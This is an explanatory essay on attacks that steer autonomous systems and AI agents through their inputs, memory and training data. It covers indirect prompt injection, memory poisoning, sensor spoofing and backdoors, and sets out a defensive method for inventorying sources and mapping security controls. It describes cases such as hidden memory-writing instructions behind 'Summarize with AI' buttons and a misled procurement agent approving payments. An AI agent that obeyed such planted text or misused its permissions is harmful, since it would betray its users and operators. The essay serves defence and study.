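# Attacks on the perception and memory of autonomous systems, and whether conventional cybersecurity covers them

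## The claim and the concepts behind it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out successive actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and software agents. In a software agent, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser or an email account. An autonomous system decides what to do next based on what it perceives, what it has stored in memory and what it learned in training. Someone who can influence any of these may be able to steer the system without breaking into a computer. Researchers disagree about how far established cybersecurity methods already cover such attacks.

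One example, from February 2026, involves "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, which open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had begun hiding extra instructions in the links behind these buttons. The assistant receives the instructions as part of the visitor's own request, and they tell it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that complies will favour the company in later, unrelated conversations. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count does not show how many assistants obeyed. A successful attempt involves no stolen password or altered code, because the visitor clicks the button and the assistant writes to its own memory in the ordinary way.

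### What conventional cybersecurity protects

Conventional cybersecurity protects software, networks and accounts through access control (rules about who may read or change what), encryption, checks that nobody has altered the code, patching of known flaws, and monitoring. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses the definition of information security in federal law, which is protecting information and systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a bank account, confidentiality means that strangers cannot read the balance, integrity means that nobody can change it except through a valid transaction, and availability means that the owner can get the money when she needs it.

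In the Microsoft case no data leaked and the assistant kept running, so confidentiality and availability were intact. Whether integrity was violated is less clear, because the assistant made the entry itself, in a session the visitor had legitimately opened, and an access log would record an authorised write. One could still call the change improper, and much of the dispute about these attacks is over what counts as "improper".

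### The decision loop

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an attempt to give the field a common vocabulary, describes agents as storing information in memory and choosing actions in a repeated cycle. A vehicle goes through a comparable cycle, with camera images and position fixes where an agent has web pages and tool results. One line of notation covers both:

a = π(o, m; θ)

Here *a* is the action and *o* is the observation, meaning everything the system takes in while running. The letter *m* stands for memory: notes, preferences, past cases or maps that the system consults in later decisions. The parameters *θ* are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The policy π is the rule that maps all of this to an action. After each step the system may also revise its memory:

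m′ = u(m, o, a)

The new memory m′ depends on the old memory, on what the system has just observed and on what it has just done.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, in which the agent draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and their results, and persistent memory. The prompt and the incoming results both belong to *o* in the notation above. The equals sign in that notation is a simplification, since a language model can respond differently to the same inputs.

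The running example is a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. It searches a recipe database, and the results become part of *o*. Its memory may hold the user's dietary restrictions from earlier conversations, so it can drop unsuitable recipes without asking again. It asks the user to pick a recipe, compares the ingredients with the pantry inventory and orders what is missing. Each action produces a new observation, and the loop runs again.

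### Three places to write

An outsider who wants this assistant to order something else could break into the shop's server or intercept the order on its way out. Conventional cybersecurity is designed to defend against both attacks. An outsider who leaves the software and the connections alone can still target *o*, *m* and *θ*.

An attacker can target what an autonomous system observes. He could publish a recipe page containing a sentence that tells any agent reading it to buy a certain brand. This is indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in material an agent will read so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The counterpart for a camera is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal and works even on systems without a learned model. *University of Texas at Austin's Spoofing a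 Superyacht at Sea* (2013) recounts how a research team, invited aboard a yacht in the Mediterranean, broadcast counterfeit GPS signals that slowly overpowered the real ones. The ship went hundreds of yards off course and, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, no alarm sounded. These types of attack have since begun to overlap. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) delivered prompt injections through physical objects by placing misleading written signs in front of the cameras of drones and vehicles controlled by language-capable models.

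A dirty lens also produces a false *o*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, separates such failures from attacks because a defence that copes with unfamiliar conditions may not hold against an opponent who adapts to it.

Memory poisoning means getting false facts or instructions into an agent's memory so that they affect later decisions. The attacker rarely needs direct access to the memory store. Because *o* is one of the inputs to the update u, a planted sentence that the agent reads today can become a note that it consults next month. If the cooking assistant's memory falsely recorded that its user had an allergy, the entry would change every later order, even if none of the recipe pages the assistant read afterward had been tampered with. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes two ways the damage grows. An agent that keeps retrieving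 and reusing a false entry can reinforce it, and an agent that shares its memory with others can contaminate theirs.

**The parameters.** Data poisoning alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker acts before the system is switched on, and the change affects every copy of the model until someone retrains or replaces it. Siu and colleagues leave training-time attacks out of their framework, so their formalism covers only *o* and *m*. Most of what researchers know about *θ* and about altered images comes from the older field of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on learned models, in training or in use, and defences against them.

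Other papers classify the attacks differently. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) also puts perception and memory among an agent's main attack surfaces. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, a Google DeepMind paper sorts attacks into six categories: perception, reasoning, memory, action, multi-agent dynamics and the human supervisor. Most of these fit the formula. Messages from other agents arrive as observations, and corrupted reasoning or action is often the effect of something false in *o* or *m*. The human supervisor does not fit, because π describes only the machine, so anyone assessing the system's security has to consider the supervisor separately.

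### The argument in premises

The claim that conventional cybersecurity leaves these attacks uncovered can be laid out as follows.

1. The actions of an autonomous system depend on *o*, *m* and *θ*.
2. Outsiders can write to *o*, *m* or *θ* without unauthorised access to the system.
3. Ordinary security controls check who sent the data and whether it changed on the way. They do not check whether it is true or whether the system should obey it. *(Disputed.)*
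4. So a gap remains: an outsider can steer the system while every control reports that all is well.

An autonomous system's actions depend on *o*, *m* and *θ* almost by definition. Whether outsiders can write to these three is an empirical question, and the answer varies by system. An agent that browses the open web takes observations from anyone who can publish a page. A robot in a locked warehouse gives outsiders fewer openings, as does a model that a company trains only on its own records.

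The claim depends mostly on its premise about ordinary controls. The way security engineers have long defined their terms supports that premise. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, limits data integrity to the constancy of data values and confidence in them, and explicitly excludes the information the values represent and the trustworthiness of their source. Under these definitions, a digital signature lets a recipient verify where data came from and that it is unaltered, but not that the data is true.

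A recent email campaign shows the difference in practice. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported on a message analysed by the security company Barracuda. The message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get through filters that rate senders by reputation. It also contained hidden text that could lead the recipient's AI assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

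The same glossary also contains evidence against the premise, and shows that the security tradition does have a concept of false data. Shirey lists "deception" among the consequences of threats, and defines it as an authorised entity receiving false data and believing it to be true. He also has an entry for "correctness integrity", the accuracy of the information behind the data, although he warns that the term is "neither well-known nor precisely defined". Most of the definitions in NIST's *integrity* entry are about improper modification. For positioning, navigation and timing services, however, integrity means the trust one can place in the *correctness* of the information, and it includes timely warnings to users when they should not rely on it. Engineers who work with satellite signals have therefore long treated truth as part of their job.

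Premise 3 also combines two different questions, whether an input is true and whether the agent has good reason to act on it. The first applies to a position reading, but an instruction to delete a file is neither true nor false, so only the second applies to it. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the same instruction is routine cleanup in one setting and sabotage in another. A filter that checks only the text must therefore block both or allow both.

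Siu and colleagues propose instead checking four things at every step. The agent must be pursuing an objective that the user authorised, and the particular action must serve that objective. The instruction must come from an authenticated source, and information must flow only where permissions allow. To run these checks, a defender needs to know which input caused the action and where that input came from. The paper specifies functions, which it calls oracles, that would supply this knowledge, but acknowledges that perfect versions may not exist. Siu and colleagues also say that their map of permissions corresponds directly to traditional access control. On their account, then, conventional security already supplies part of the answer but lacks a way to link an input to the action it caused. They claim only that authentication and access control "may be insufficient" for agents.

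The glossaries are enough to refute the premise if it means that no established control deals with truth or authority. The premise is plausible if it means that the controls most operators already run do not settle questions of truth or authority on their own. The gap is then in operators' practice, and its size depends on what each operator has installed.

### Raghavan and Schneier's version

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, make a more sweeping argument. They start from a model of decision-making that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act, and start again. Observing corresponds to *o*. Orienting means interpreting what one sees, and it draws on *m* and *θ*. They attach risks to every step:

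- Observe: adversarial examples, prompt injection and sensor spoofing.
- Orient: poisoned training data, manipulated context and backdoors.
- Decide: corruption through further training, and objectives that differ from the intended ones.
- Act: manipulated outputs and hijacked tool calls.

Some of these need no attacker. A system can acquire the wrong objective through its developers' mistakes alone.

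For Boyd, getting inside an adversary's loop meant acting on current information while the adversary was still reacting to old information. Raghavan and Schneier argue that the adversary of an AI agent is inside the loop in a more literal sense, because he supplies the observations. The operator cannot simply shut him out, since an agent's usefulness comes largely from reading sources that nobody has vetted. Running the loop faster worsens the problem because it leaves less time for verification.

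They trace the problem to the design of language models, building on the programmer Simon Willison, who described prompt injection in 2022. A model receives its instructions and the text it reads as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and no mechanism gives some tokens more authority than others. They also object to the proposed remedies. If developers put markers around untrusted text or rank instructions by priority, attackers will write the same markers or claim the highest rank. A second model that checks the first can be attacked too. They conclude that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs".

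These attacks can also persist. An attacker can plant text on the web, wait for a developer to collect it for training, and exploit the result years later. In a running agent, the compromise remains in conversation history and cached responses. Summarising the history carries the injected text into the summary. Deleting the history removes the injected text, but also the context the agent needs. This has been compared to Ken Thompson's "trusting trust" attack of 1984, in which a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) passes its corruption to whatever it builds, including new compilers.

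They conclude that designers face a trilemma, in which an agent can have any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent checks everything, but slowly, because in their view AI cannot do the checking. A fast and secure agent has deliberately limited abilities. To resolve the trilemma, they call for "semantic integrity", the verification of what data means as well as whether it has changed, but they concede that nobody knows how to do this.

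In their essay, Raghavan and Schneier report no experiments or measurements of how often attacks succeed. Their comparisons with autoimmune disease and cancer genes illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. It is fair to say that models mix instructions with data, but it does not follow that every defence must fail. Their survey of remedies identifies an obvious line of attack against each one but does not show how often that attack would succeed.

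Raghavan and Schneier's trilemma is also an assertion, since they define none of its three terms precisely enough for anyone to check it. A short piece of ordinary code that blocks payments to unknown accounts adds almost no delay and cannot fall for a prompt injection, because it doesn't process prose. Raghavan and Schneier could reply that an agent restricted this way is less capable, which puts it in their fast and secure category. That seems right, but then the choice is no longer between absolutes, and a designer can measure how much capability the agent loses for a given amount of security.

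*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* overstates its case in two places. The first is the claim that one cannot build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog objected that hospitals and governments are reliable enough even though they are made up of fallible people, and the essay credits replication with keeping services available when their parts fail. The second is the contrast between the text an agent reads and the radar of Boyd's pilots, whose signals "couldn't lie about physics". The yacht's receivers were picking up real radio waves, and the position was still false.

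Schneier and Raghavan (2026) later argued, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, that resisting prompt injection needs fundamental advances in AI science. But a month after that, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treated prompt injection as only the first of seven stages in an attack, similar to the stages defenders use to describe ordinary malware. The later stages include gaining privileges, persisting in the system and spreading to others. If they are right, a defender who cannot prevent the injection still has six chances to stop the attack, and some of the tools for doing so are conventional.

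## Listing everything that can influence a system's decisions

Someone securing an autonomous system can begin by listing everything that feeds into its observations, memory and parameters. A company's usual asset register covers computers, software and accounts, so it would include the mail server but not the strangers who can write to the mailbox. If an agent reads the mail, those strangers can influence its decisions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) notes that not every threat applies to every agent and asks what information would help someone assess a particular system. Much of that information fits in a table.

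### The procedure

1. List the sources, and split any source that different people can write to. A shop controls its product page but customers write the reviews below it, so the page and the reviews are separate sources.
2. Record who can write to each source, including people who do so legitimately. Training data can have unexpected authors. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, point out that some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy one of the domains and replace its content.
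3. Record whether anyone can check the source's origin, and what the check would establish.
4. Record how long the influence lasts. A camera image matters for seconds, a note until somebody deletes it, and training data until somebody retrains or replaces the model.
5. Record which actions the source can affect.
6. Look for copying between sources, and add the writers of the original to the row for the copy.

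The copying step often changes the table most. One way to do it is to draw each source as a point, with an arrow wherever the system copies material from one source to another. Anyone who can write to a source can influence every source that can be reached from it by following the arrows, and that influence lasts as long as any of those sources keeps the material. For example, if an agent takes notes on its email, everyone who can email it also belongs in the notes row. The step is finished when following the arrows again adds no new names to any row.

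### Two worked examples

The first invented system is a purchasing agent for a small manufacturer. It reads email and web pages, keeps notes on suppliers, and places orders without a person approving each one. A second agent, which handles invoices, sends it messages about late or disputed payments.

| Source | Who can write to it | Can anyone check its origin? | How long its influence lasts | Actions it affects in normal use |
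|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from staff | Employees with a login | Yes, through the login | One task | All |
| Email | Anyone with the address | The sending domain, often | One task, or longer if the agent takes notes | Replies, choice of supplier |
| Web pages | Site owners, and customers who post reviews | The site, but rarely the author of a review | One task, or longer if the agent takes notes | Choice of supplier and product |
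| Tool results, such as stock levels | The tool's operator and whoever supplies its data | The operator, but rarely the data | One task | Quantities, timing |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Yes, if the developer signs each version | As long as the tool stays installed | Choice of tool |
| Notes | The agent, and through it the authors of email and web pages | Only if each note records its source | Until somebody deletes them | All later orders |
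| Summaries of earlier work | The agent, from anything it has read | Rarely | The rest of the task, or longer | All remaining steps |
| Messages from the invoice agent | That agent, and anyone who can mislead it | The sender, but not the reason for the message | One task, or longer if the agent takes notes | Whether to keep ordering from a supplier |
| The model | Its developer and the authors of its training text | The developer, but rarely each text | Until somebody retrains or replaces it | All |

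An attacker can cause actions that the last column doesn't list. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page could prompt any action the agent's tools allow. A cautious reviewer should therefore enter "all" in every row unless code outside the model rules some actions out.

The second system is a driverless delivery vehicle with cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite-positioning receiver and a stored map. The map's supplier sends regular updates, and the vehicles add temporary notes about closed roads.

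| Source | Who can write to it | Can anyone check its origin? | How long its influence lasts | Actions it affects in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Anyone who can place, alter or light up an object in view | No | Seconds, or longer if the vehicle notes a closure | Steering, braking, obeying signs |
| Lidar readings | Anyone who can place an object nearby or aim a laser at the sensor | Rarely | Seconds, or longer if the vehicle notes a closure | Braking, avoiding obstacles |
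| Satellite position | The satellites' operators, and anyone nearby with a suitable transmitter | Depends on the signal and the receiver | As long as the false signal, plus recovery | Route, place on the map |
| Stored map | The supplier, the operator, and anyone who can mislead a vehicle that reports closures | The file, but only partly the facts in it | Until a correction arrives | Route, speed |
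| Delivery orders | Dispatchers, and customers who enter addresses | The account | One trip | Destination |
| The driving models | Their developers, and whoever supplies or labels the training data | The developer, but rarely each example | Until somebody retrains or replaces them | All driving |

The last column matters more here because separate components handle separate jobs. A false lidar reading can make the vehicle brake or take another road, but it cannot change the delivery address. That separation weakens if designers pass camera images to a language-capable model, because a sign can then carry a prompt injection.

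Some attacks involve two rows at once. A backdoor in an image classifier typically requires the attacker to plant a trigger in the training data and later show the same trigger to the running system. A reviewer who considers each row alone may decide that a few odd training images and a sticker on a lamp post are each harmless, and miss that together they can form a backdoor attack.

### Sources that are easy to overlook

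A first draft of the list will probably include staff requests, email and cameras. Sources that look like part of the system, such as tool descriptions, are easier to overlook. An agent chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each, usually written by the tool's developer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that misleading descriptions make agents choose unreliably and that agents pick persuasively described tools more often. The agencies give no figures for this effect, but recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language. They also warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. A tool's description and its results need separate rows in the list, because the description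 can influence the agent before it has used the tool.

Summaries cause a different problem, because they can lose the origin of a claim. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software may have the model write a summary and continue from that. Suppose a stranger emails the purchasing agent to say that a supplier has a new bank account. If the summary reads "supplier's bank account changed", the agent's own record now states the stranger's claim as fact. The row for summaries should therefore name everyone whose words can reach them, even though only the agent writes them.

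An agent may also give too much weight to messages from other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and whose output other agents trust. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

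Authenticating messages between agents would expose a forged message, but it would not help if the invoice agent had itself been misled, because its message would be genuine. According to the guidance, some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, so an inventory made at deployment may omit agents created later.

### Using the published lists

Three published lists help to complete the inventory, and they differ in what they classify. The first is NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025), and NIST still cited this edition in January 2026. It first separates predictive AI, which mostly assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces content. It then sorts attacks by when they occur in the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities are easy to turn into rows of the inventory. For example, "resource control" is the ability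 to change documents or web pages that a generative model will take in.

NIST's index has no separate class for memory. Vassilev and colleagues mention memory as a possible feature of agents, and they place the nearest attack, poisoning a collection of documents that a system searches for answers, under indirect prompt injection. They treat lidar as a kind of image data and discuss stickers on road signs under "evasion", their term for attacks that use adversarial examples. The index has no class for sensor spoofing because the document covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and spoofing works without a learned model. A team that relied on this taxonomy alone could therefore miss the vehicle's positioning row.

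MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at successive points in an operation, and techniques for achieving them. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a training company's guide, published research or a documented incident supports every technique. That covers a wide range of evidence, so ATLAS also grades the techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

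- Feasible: it worked in a research setting.
- Demonstrated: it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker used it in a real incident.

A reviewer short of time can start with the techniques marked "Realized", though a technique may have a lower grade only because nobody has reported its use.

ATLAS changes quickly. Version 5.0.0, from October 2025, had 66 techniques. The edition last modified on 27 May 2026 has 101, grouped under 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases, so an inventory should record which version it uses.

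ATLAS explicitly covers attacks on memory. Its technique "AI Agent Context Poisoning" has one sub-technique for memory and another for the thread, meaning the current conversation. Zenity, the security company that helped write these entries, describes the aim as a persistent change in the agent's behaviour. ATLAS covers physical sensors less clearly. In a 2025 copy of the catalogue kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, the entry "Physical Countermeasures" includes stickers, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs that disrupt or degrade sensors. That wording fits a blinded camera better than a receiver that works normally but reports a false position.

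The third list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, launched in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of web security flaws (OWASP, 2025). Memory has its own entry, ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning), and messages between agents come under ASI07. In the launch post, OWASP says the risks are not theoretical and cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini beside ASI06, but no case beside ASI07. Tool descriptions fit best under ASI04, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents. Because the list is about software, none of its ten headings names a physical sensor. The list also mixes causes with consequences. ASI08, for instance, covers failures that cascade from one component to the next, which a false input from almost any row could start.

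A reviewer can check the inventory by looking for the row that each entry in the lists would affect. If there is no such row, either the entry does not apply or the inventory is incomplete. The purchasing agent's table fails this check because it has no row for the agent's settings and standing instructions, which an attacker could alter using the ATLAS technique "Modify AI Agent Configuration". Administrators and any program with access to the file that stores them can change these settings and instructions, and a change lasts until someone notices it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP and ATLAS for this kind of review. For the delivery vehicle, the engineers' wiring diagram is a better starting point, because none of the three lists has an obvious place for a counterfeit satellite signal.

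### What the attacker knows and can try

The harm an attacker can do through a source also depends on what they know about the model and how often they can test their attempts. Research results vary greatly with the assumptions about both. Three levels of access cover most cases.

An attacker who has the full model knows its design and parameters. He can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and repeat the calculation until he gets the output he wants. Researchers call this a white-box attack and use it to test the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box because knowing the system includes knowing its defence.

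In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, and has to find an input that works by trial and error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers.

An attacker who can only supply content can send an email, publish a page or put up a sign, but he does not see how the model responds. At most he sees an indirect result, such as an order arriving.

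An attacker can often improve his chances by training a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, and using the result on the real target. This is possible because attacks on one model often work on others, and it is easier when a model's parameters are public. Someone who can only email the purchasing agent might rent the model it runs on, test many messages in private and send the one that worked best.

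Real attackers sometimes use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made using techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The sample left out pages that the detector had confidently misjudged, so it cannot show how common more sophisticated attacks are.

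A success rate from a white-box test may therefore greatly overstate what a stranger with an email account can achieve, and a low rate from a content-only test can understate the risk if the attacker could have practised on the same model. So each row of the inventory should also record the highest level of access that anyone who can write to that input could plausibly obtain. For the purchasing agent's email row, that level is query access if anyone can rent the model, and full access if its parameters are public.

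## Checking what existing security controls already cover

The inventory shows who can influence a system. An operator's existing controls usually stop some of those people, and it makes sense to check which people they stop before buying anything new. One test case is the stranger's email to the purchasing agent about a supplier's new bank account, this time with hidden instructions to save the new details in the agent's notes.

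### Eight controls

Authentication verifies who is sending a message or making a request. It keeps people without a login from giving the purchasing agent orders as if they were staff, and it can stop an outsider from posing as the invoice agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and authenticating every call between agents in both directions. But the stranger doesn't need a false identity, because he can write from his own domain and the mail server will correctly confirm that the message came from there. Authentication doesn't help a camera either, because the light from a road sign has no sender to identify. For training data, it restricts who can upload to a company's own dataset, but it doesn't control who wrote the web pages that a model's developer collected.

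Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, and the protocols that protect web traffic also detect changes made in transit. Someone who controls the local network therefore can't rewrite a supplier's page while the agent loads it. But if a customer review on that page contains a planted instruction, the encrypted connection delivers it intact. Encrypting the agent's notes protects them from someone who steals the disk, but not from the agent itself, which has to be able to write to them.

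Digital signatures are most useful for items that should rarely change, such as tool descriptions, stored maps and model files. Similarly, if the publisher of a training set lists a cryptographic fingerprint beside each file's web address, users can detect when an attacker has bought an expired domain and replaced the files there. Neither technique shows that a web page is safe to act on, and a correctly signed map can still contain a false road closure reported by a misled vehicle.

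Input validation compares an input with what the system expects. It works well when the acceptable values are few or have clear limits. For example, a system can require a quantity to be a positive whole number, and a vehicle can reject a position reading that puts it 40 kilometres from where it was a second ago. Input validation would still accept a false position that drifts slowly, or a clear training photograph with a plausible but wrong label.

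Free text is much harder to validate. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* that the idea of an "input sanitization failure" needs rethinking for agents. They have a point, because a programmer can specify in advance which characters are dangerous in a database field, whereas the danger of a sentence depends on the agent's task.

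Access control stops people without permission from editing an agent's notes directly, but they can get the agent to do it for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that has broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies also describe systems that check permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later takes over a component can keep using an outdated approval. Access control can also limit what an agent can do once someone has misled it.

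Patching replaces faulty code. A supplier can patch the notes database or the lidar software, but can't patch a language model's tendency to follow a planted sentence, because no particular line of code causes it. The developer can retrain the model or change the software around it, and must then test whether other behaviour has changed. NIST treats this as an open problem and has requested information on how updating an agent differs from updating traditional software and AI that doesn't act on its own. An attacker who controls the update channel can also replace the model.

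Malware detection searches files for known malicious code and watches running programs for suspicious behaviour. It can catch an infected attachment, or code hidden in a tool or in the file that holds a model. But the stranger's email contains only prose, and a backdoor in a model's parameters is a pattern in numbers rather than code. A scanner can still help later in an attack. In one case the agencies describe, a phishing email leads an agent to download malware, which a scanner might catch even if it missed the instruction in the email.

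Logging does not directly stop attacks. An ordinary log would show that the purchasing agent wrote a note on Monday and paid an invoice on Friday, and that it was allowed to do both. David C recommends recording enough to detect suspicious activity, which may include the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its use of tools. An investigator could then find the email that preceded the note. He also suggests investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that logs can be huge and repetitive, that tools may act outside the part of the system that operators monitor, and that an agent may respond differently when given the same prompt again, which makes a failure hard to reproduce.

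The table assumes that each control works as intended.

| Control | What it stops on the perception path | What it stops on the memory path | What it stops on the training path | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Outsiders posing as staff or as another agent | Outsiders logging in to the memory store | Outsiders uploading to a private dataset | Harmful content from a genuine sender, and anything placed in front of a camera |
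| Encryption | Spying on or altering data on its way to the system | Reading notes from a stolen disk | Spying on or altering training data in transit | Content that was false before anyone encrypted it |
| Signatures | Altered maps, messages and tool descriptions | Changes to signed notes | Substituted datasets and model files | False content with a valid signature, and files signed with a stolen key |
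| Input validation | Malformed or impossible values | Entries with values outside an approved list | Damaged files and impossible labels | Plausible falsehoods, and instructions in ordinary prose |
| Access control | Outsiders changing internal documents | Outsiders editing notes directly | Outsiders changing stored datasets and models | Changes a misled agent makes with its own permissions |
| Patching | Attacks on flaws in browsers, mail software and sensor software | Attacks on flaws in the database | Attacks on flaws in the training software | Attacks that exploit what the model has learned |
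| Malware detection | Infected attachments and tools | Malicious files stored among the notes | Malicious code packed with a model or dataset | Misleading text, images and signals, and backdoors in the parameters |
| Logging | Nothing, but it can link an action to an input | Nothing, but it can show what the agent read before writing a note | Nothing, but it can show which data went into a model | Everything, until someone examines the log |

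The stranger's email can get past all eight controls as many companies would configure them. Input validation would prevent the theft if it also blocked payments to unknown accounts, as discussed with the trilemma. This works because the finance department can keep a list of suppliers' bank accounts and prevent the agent from editing it. But nobody can list every legitimate sentence in an email or every legitimate view of a street.

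### How new the problem is

Security engineers encountered several of these attacks long before language models existed. Six precedents show which parts of the problem they had already recognised.

**False data in the power grid.** Operators of a power grid can't measure everything directly, so they estimate its condition from meter readings. In a simplified model,

z = Hx + e

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the true condition of the grid, *H* describes how the readings depend on that condition, and *e* stands for small measurement errors. The operator calculates x̂, the estimate that fits the readings best. If the mismatch ‖z − Hx̂‖ is too large, some of the readings are probably wrong.

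Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 how to defeat this check. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by an amount *c*, and who knows *H*, adds *Hc* to the readings. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the mismatch stays exactly the same:

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The operator sees readings that are consistent but wrong. This anticipates the adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs false data to pass the defender's check, and the same method applies to any vehicle that checks its sensors against one another. However, the attacker has to alter particular meters or their messages, so access control and authentication still matter. Grid operators also know *H*, so they can calculate which meters to protect. If the readings the attacker can't reach are enough to determine *x* on their own, he cannot hide any shift. Nobody has an equally exact formula for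 what a camera should see on a street.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. One version recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them during the attack, so the plant appeared to be running as usual. The replayed readings were real but out of date, which shows that a reading has to be current as well as genuine. The attack also shows that human supervisors can be deceived along with the machine. But Stuxnet first had to break in, using unpatched flaws in Windows and drivers signed with stolen certificates, whereas an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign without breaking into any system.

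**DNS cache poisoning.** The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. The servers that look up these names store the answers temporarily. If an attacker's forged answer arrives before the real one, the server stores it and sends visitors to the wrong place until the entry expires. A poisoned note in an agent's memory works similarly.

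Engineers made forged answers harder to pass off as real, and later added signatures. Signatures work well here because a domain's owner decides which address is correct, so any answer that comes from the owner is correct. Some of an agent's notes can also be checked with someone who has the authority to confirm them. The supplier knows its own bank account, for example, so a call to a number already on file would expose the stranger's lie. But no one has that kind of authority over whether a supplier is reliable.

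In 1984, Ken Thompson described a corrupted compiler that put a backdoor in the programs it built without leaving a trace in their source code. Inspecting only the source would miss the backdoor, much as reading a model's documentation would miss one in its parameters. Thompson's attacker had to control the compiler, but someone who poisons training data may only need to contribute some of the text. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for corrupted compilers, which rebuilds the compiler from its source with the help of a second, independent compiler and checks whether the result is identical to the original. Models have no comparable test, because two training runs on the same data normally produce different parameters and no document specifies what the parameters should be.

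**Biba's integrity model**, which Kenneth Biba proposed at MITRE in 1977, ranks programs and data by how trustworthy they are. Under its strictest rules, a program may not read data ranked below it or write to data ranked above it. A looser version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its rank to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under this policy, a purchasing agent that had opened the stranger's email could no longer write to its trusted notes or place orders.

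Biba's model comes closest of the six in principle, because it treats reading itself as dangerous. In practice, an agent that reads email all day would drop to the lowest rank within minutes and stay there. Someone has to decide when information from a low-ranked source is good enough to use, and Biba's rules give no method for deciding. The ranks also reflect where data came from, and a highly ranked satellite receiver can still pick up a counterfeit signal.

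Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988. He described a compiler on a commercial computer system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user asked the compiler to save some output and named the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the permission checks worked as designed and still let it overwrite the billing records.

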